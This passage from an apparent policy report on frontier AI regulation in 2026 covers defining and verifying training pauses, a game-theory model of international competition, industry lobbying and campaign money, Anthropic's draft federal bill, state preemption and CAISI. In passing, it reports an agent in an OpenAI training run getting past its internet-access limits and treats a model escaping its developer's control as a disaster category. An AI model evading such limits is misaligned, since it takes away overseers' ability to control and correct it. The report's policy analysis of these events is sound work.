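These measures also make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out.

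### Deciding what stops

Even a simple ban or pause must define what has to stop. The developers' own pauses in 2026 show how much detail this takes, even for a company that knows its systems well.

OpenAI paused training on Astra for a little over two weeks in the summer, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, describes a narrower pause, covering reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and a separate hold on the company's largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Both companies could continue much of their other work.

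In September, after an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Newspapers summarised this as a pause in training. Legislators who used the same words in a law would have to define tool use, specify which models were the most capable, and decide whether safety tests should stop too, since a developer may need them to find out what went wrong.

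Recursive self-improvement is the hardest thing to define, and it is also what most worries people who want a slowdown. It means that an AI system helps to build a better system, which helps to build a better one still. Some of this is routine, since models write training data for other models and engineers use them to find bugs. A ban on any AI help would stop ordinary software work at every developer.

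A law could instead limit the share of the work that AI does, but whether a company exceeds the limit depends heavily on how that share is measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that, by another of Anthropic's measures, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic would have exceeded a 50% limit on the first measure but not on the second. The second measure also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which a regulator would have to repeat or take on trust.

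Banning only fully automated research, as the SAFE AI Act might allow, gives a clearer line, but a company could comply by having people approve what the agents do. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and ten employees review them in eight-hour shifts, each employee has 4.8 minutes per change. They would approve every change but probably understand few of them. Lawmakers would have to specify how much time, knowledge and power to refuse the reviewers must have, which is a targeted rule about oversight.

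### Checking a pause and ending it

Some pauses are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Any customer can check whether a product has been suspended by trying to use it. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so an inspector with access to a data centre's records could probably spot one above a cap. Automated research is far harder to detect, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon, and their power use may look much the same. An inspector would have to read the company's logs to tell the difference. Fortune reported that some experts want an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control, but this would be harder to verify because research projects are harder to count than missiles.

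A pause also needs a condition for ending. The 2023 letter proposed a minimum period, which is easy to check but doesn't require anything to be safer when it ends. The Future of Life Institute's condition depends on scientists agreeing about safety, but they might never agree, and it is unclear who would decide that they had. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company would judge its own readiness. Its August pause shows the weakness of relying on that judgment. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and the agent that prompted the wider pause got past its restrictions 23 days later.

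Lutnick's order of 12 June was to last "until further notice" and set no test for Anthropic to pass. In his letter of 30 June, he reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he defined no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic ended up with a measurable result, a filter that stopped the technique more than 99% of the time. If the original order had required that, the company would have known on the first evening what it had to do to get its models back.

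## Company lobbying and competition between countries

In June, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models. Staff at CAISI, which the department runs, seem to have tested one of them only days earlier. If officials had expert test results available and made little use of them, lack of knowledge can't fully explain why the order was so broad. Another explanation is that governments could regulate frontier AI better than they do, but choose not to or let others talk them out of it. They might do this because each country fears losing ground if it acts alone, or because companies shape the rules they have to follow.

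### A two-country game

Suppose that countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for frontier AI. Strict rules cost a country 1 point in slower growth. A country that is lax while the other is strict takes a lead worth 3 points, and the strict country loses 3. Each lax country also causes accidents that cost both countries 2 points. (All the points are invented.)

If both countries are strict, each gets −1. If both are lax, each suffers two sets of accidents and gets −4. If only A is lax, A gets 3 − 2 = +1 and B gets −1 − 3 − 2 = −6. So A does better by being lax whatever B does, since +1 beats −1 and −4 beats −6. The same is true for B, so both get −4 when they could have had −1. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that discourages a single company from slowing down.

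The result depends on the numbers. A country gains from lax rules as long as the lead they give it plus the burden they spare it (3 + 1 = 4) is more than the harm its own laxness does to it (2). For a light rule, such as a duty to report incidents, the lead and the burden might each be only 0.5. Their sum is then less than 2, so each country does better with the rule even if the other never adopts it.

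The game also changes if one lax country is enough to cause a disaster in which both countries lose 6 points, and a second lax country does no further harm. With the original cost and lead, each country then prefers to match the other's rules, whether strict or lax.

| A's rules | B's rules | A's score, costly rule | A's score, cheap rule | A's score, shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
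| Lax | Strict | +1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Strict | Lax | −6 | −3 | −10 |
| Lax | Lax | −4 | −4 | −6 |

When a disaster would affect both countries, each only needs to be confident that the other will be strict, so diplomatic talks that build confidence could be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by breaking its promise, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties.

### Where the game fits the facts

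The EU's hesitation in September 2026 fits the game quite well. The Indian Express reported that, after a meeting of senior officials on 4 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and her commissioners were asking whether stricter regulation would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. They had not reached a final conclusion by the end of the month. Many other governments were waiting to see what the United States and China would do.

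The EU, however, has few frontier developers, so it has little lead to lose. Its fear is closer to one that French president Emmanuel Macron expressed in 2025. He said that if the Americans and Chinese had all the leading companies, Europe might have the world's best regulations, "but we won't be regulating anything". In her annual speech on 16 September, von der Leyen proposed cooperation rather than new duties. According to Mondaq, she said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, and would work with countries such as Canada and the UK to evaluate models.

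Trump has made the race argument more directly, saying that regulation would hurt innovation and give ground to China. When he met President Xi Jinping in Washington that month, they did not agree on safety protocols but did agree to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US side also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Talks like these could help if both governments fear a shared disaster. If each would rather be lax whatever the other does, the talks will achieve little without a way to check compliance.

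The game fits less well where governments have already acted alone. The EU passed its AI Act without waiting for other governments, and California regulated frontier developers even though most American ones are based there. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, so it resembles the cheap rule in the table. China also has its own rules, especially to censor what chatbots say. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long delay or a cap on compute than against requiring incident reports.

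The game also treats each country as a single player with one aim. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Those chips would help Chinese developers directly, whereas a reporting duty would barely slow American ones. Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but an administration that approves them is not putting its lead over China above everything else.

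### What the lobbying filings show

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two used the one in the lobbying statute.

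Lobbying spending has grown fast. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Including the third quarter, the two companies spent about $9.4 million in nine months, almost as much as CAISI's appropriation for the whole year.

These sums are ordinary for large technology companies. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google often spends more than $3 million. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That figure covers every AI subject, from copyright to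 data centres.

Spending totals also don't show which side a company was on. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported lobbying on chip export controls, which it wants tightened, and on a bill to make data centres pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models and on safety oversight. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about winning government support for the industry as about "deterring regulation".

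### Campaign money on both sides

AI developers, investors and executives gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for tighter limits on election spending, argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters.

The network Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter ones, and Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has given millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it is spent on elections. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections and Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million, according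 to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Publicly claimed totals for these funds are often larger than those in official filings. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025. That figure covers the whole network. The group's main political committee told the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million by the end of that year (Leading the Future, 2026). By 14 October 2026, the main committee had paid out $52.2 million, including $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*, so adding those committees' spending to the main committee's total would count the same money twice.

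The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act. Sledge calculates from official records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores's race. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

The race may have frightened other legislators, but it also lost the winners support. Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff protested. The AI networks then largely avoided close general-election races, which received only 5% of their direct spending. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. In Florida it spent over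 $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

So the money did not produce a Congress opposed to regulation, but it could still help stop a bill, because blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Republicans will have 44 seats in January, so a donor who wants no law only has to keep 41 of them opposed.

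### Zuckerberg's call and the fear of "moat digging"

Executives can also go straight to the president. In mid-August 2026, officials briefed Trump and several developers on an industry watchdog modelled on FINRA, which would have examined advanced models before release. Trump then called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who told him he opposed the idea, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relays a Politico report based on unnamed sources. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg had only asked Trump to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach, not to drop the plan.

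Zuckerberg publicly cited China as his reason. In an essay that month, he wrote that a policy delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership". He treated the lead as both valuable and easily lost, but did not explain why a developer would lose its lead by briefly delaying a release if it continued its research.

There is no proof that the call changed anything, since the White House was still considering the plan afterwards. But the options were already mild. Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry, not government, would have run both of the regulators under consideration in early September.

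Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from that law while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or seeking rules that keep smaller rivals out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down.

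Ferguson's suspicion is more convincing about the exemption than about the safety rules. An agreement among today's leading companies to limit what they build could protect their positions, so someone outside them would have to supervise it. The safety rules Anthropic has proposed would not apply to a start-up until it was already big. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), they would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

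### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared privately with a few congressional offices. Critics said it protected developers from the government. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let officials block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

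Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt one on its own. To suspend Fable 5 under such a law, Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that a flaw in its safeguards created an imminent danger on that scale, instead of simply sending a letter.

The bill would also have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of California's SB 53. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company said then that it preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations" but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

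In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi accused Anthropic of worrying more about enforcement against itself than about the government's power to enforce rules on everyone. He also objected to the timing, since the bill could have passed before the new Congress arrived. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways, mainly in its emergency shutdown power and the agency's authority to write rules. But he pointed out that a president could abuse those powers against a company he disliked, so someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit them. He also thought the draft gave auditors better access to information.

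Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had published in June into legal language, because policymakers had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill. He said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't also limit regulation, so a workable bill had to address preemption. He promised to revise that part to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi called this an improvement but still unacceptable.

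The draft shows that a company can want regulation and still try to weaken the parts that would restrict it most. The June suspension gave Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge involved. But a threshold of $1 billion would rule out early action against smaller dangers. The federal government would also need good evidence to meet the threshold, so a developer would be safer from a suspension when officials knew less about its model.

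### One national rule or many state ones

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a tax bill. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported that Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that without a federal plan there would be neither state action nor a national policy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

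In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to do it.

The House draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, Trahan's office said, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman and co-founder of Public First, objected that the draft turned a minimum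 standard into a maximum, so states could not respond to new dangers. Trahan's revision in November would displace only state laws weaker than the federal law.

Industry groups mostly argue for a single federal rule on grounds of cost and speed. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), Leading the Future called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win. An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal rule.

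So far the patchwork of state laws is small. A developer that always reports serious incidents within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Compliance would become harder if many more states passed laws, especially if they defined incidents or counted training compute differently, and hardest if one state required something that another forbade.

A better argument for national rules is that expertise is scarce. If the country had only 100 people able to test frontier models, dividing them among 50 states would leave each with two. This argument works only if the federal government employs the testers, and it doesn't justify cancelling state rules before Congress has passed its own. The 99–1 vote shows that almost no senator would accept that particular ban on state rules, but it doesn't show that the Senate would vote for strict rules.

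### CAISI as a test case

The US government already has a small group of frontier AI experts at CAISI, which can help show whether it lacks the ability to regulate frontier AI or the will to do so. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are widely considered among the strongest in Washington. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

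In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. A conflict of interest would have been a fair concern, since he would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models, but Christiano kept his job despite his history at OpenAI. In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

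CAISI also had little influence when officials suspended Anthropic's models that month. Its leader at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. According to Transformer, the outcome depended more on a contest among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. No law required any of them to listen to CAISI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

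Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The move is a reasonable response to what went wrong in June.

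Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes its results, which suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders without being silenced. Publication lets outsiders notice if a government ignores its testers' findings, a protection CAISI currently lacks.

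One way to sort CAISI's problems is to ask how soon a president who wanted to fix them could do so.

| Problem | What would fix it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments stay unpublished | A decision by the administration | Days |
| Officials make little use of test results | A requirement to consult CAISI before acting | Days |
| No permanent director | An appointment | Weeks or months |
| Too few testers | Money from Congress, then hiring and clearances | A year or more |
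| No power to demand access to a model | An act of Congress | Probably more than a year |

The government failed to use capacity it already had when it left reports unpublished and neglected test results. The administration may have stopped publication for security reasons, since details of a model's hacking ability could help attackers, but the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. The government also lacks enough testers and the necessary legal power, partly because of earlier political choices. Even a president determined to regulate frontier AI would have to wait for both.
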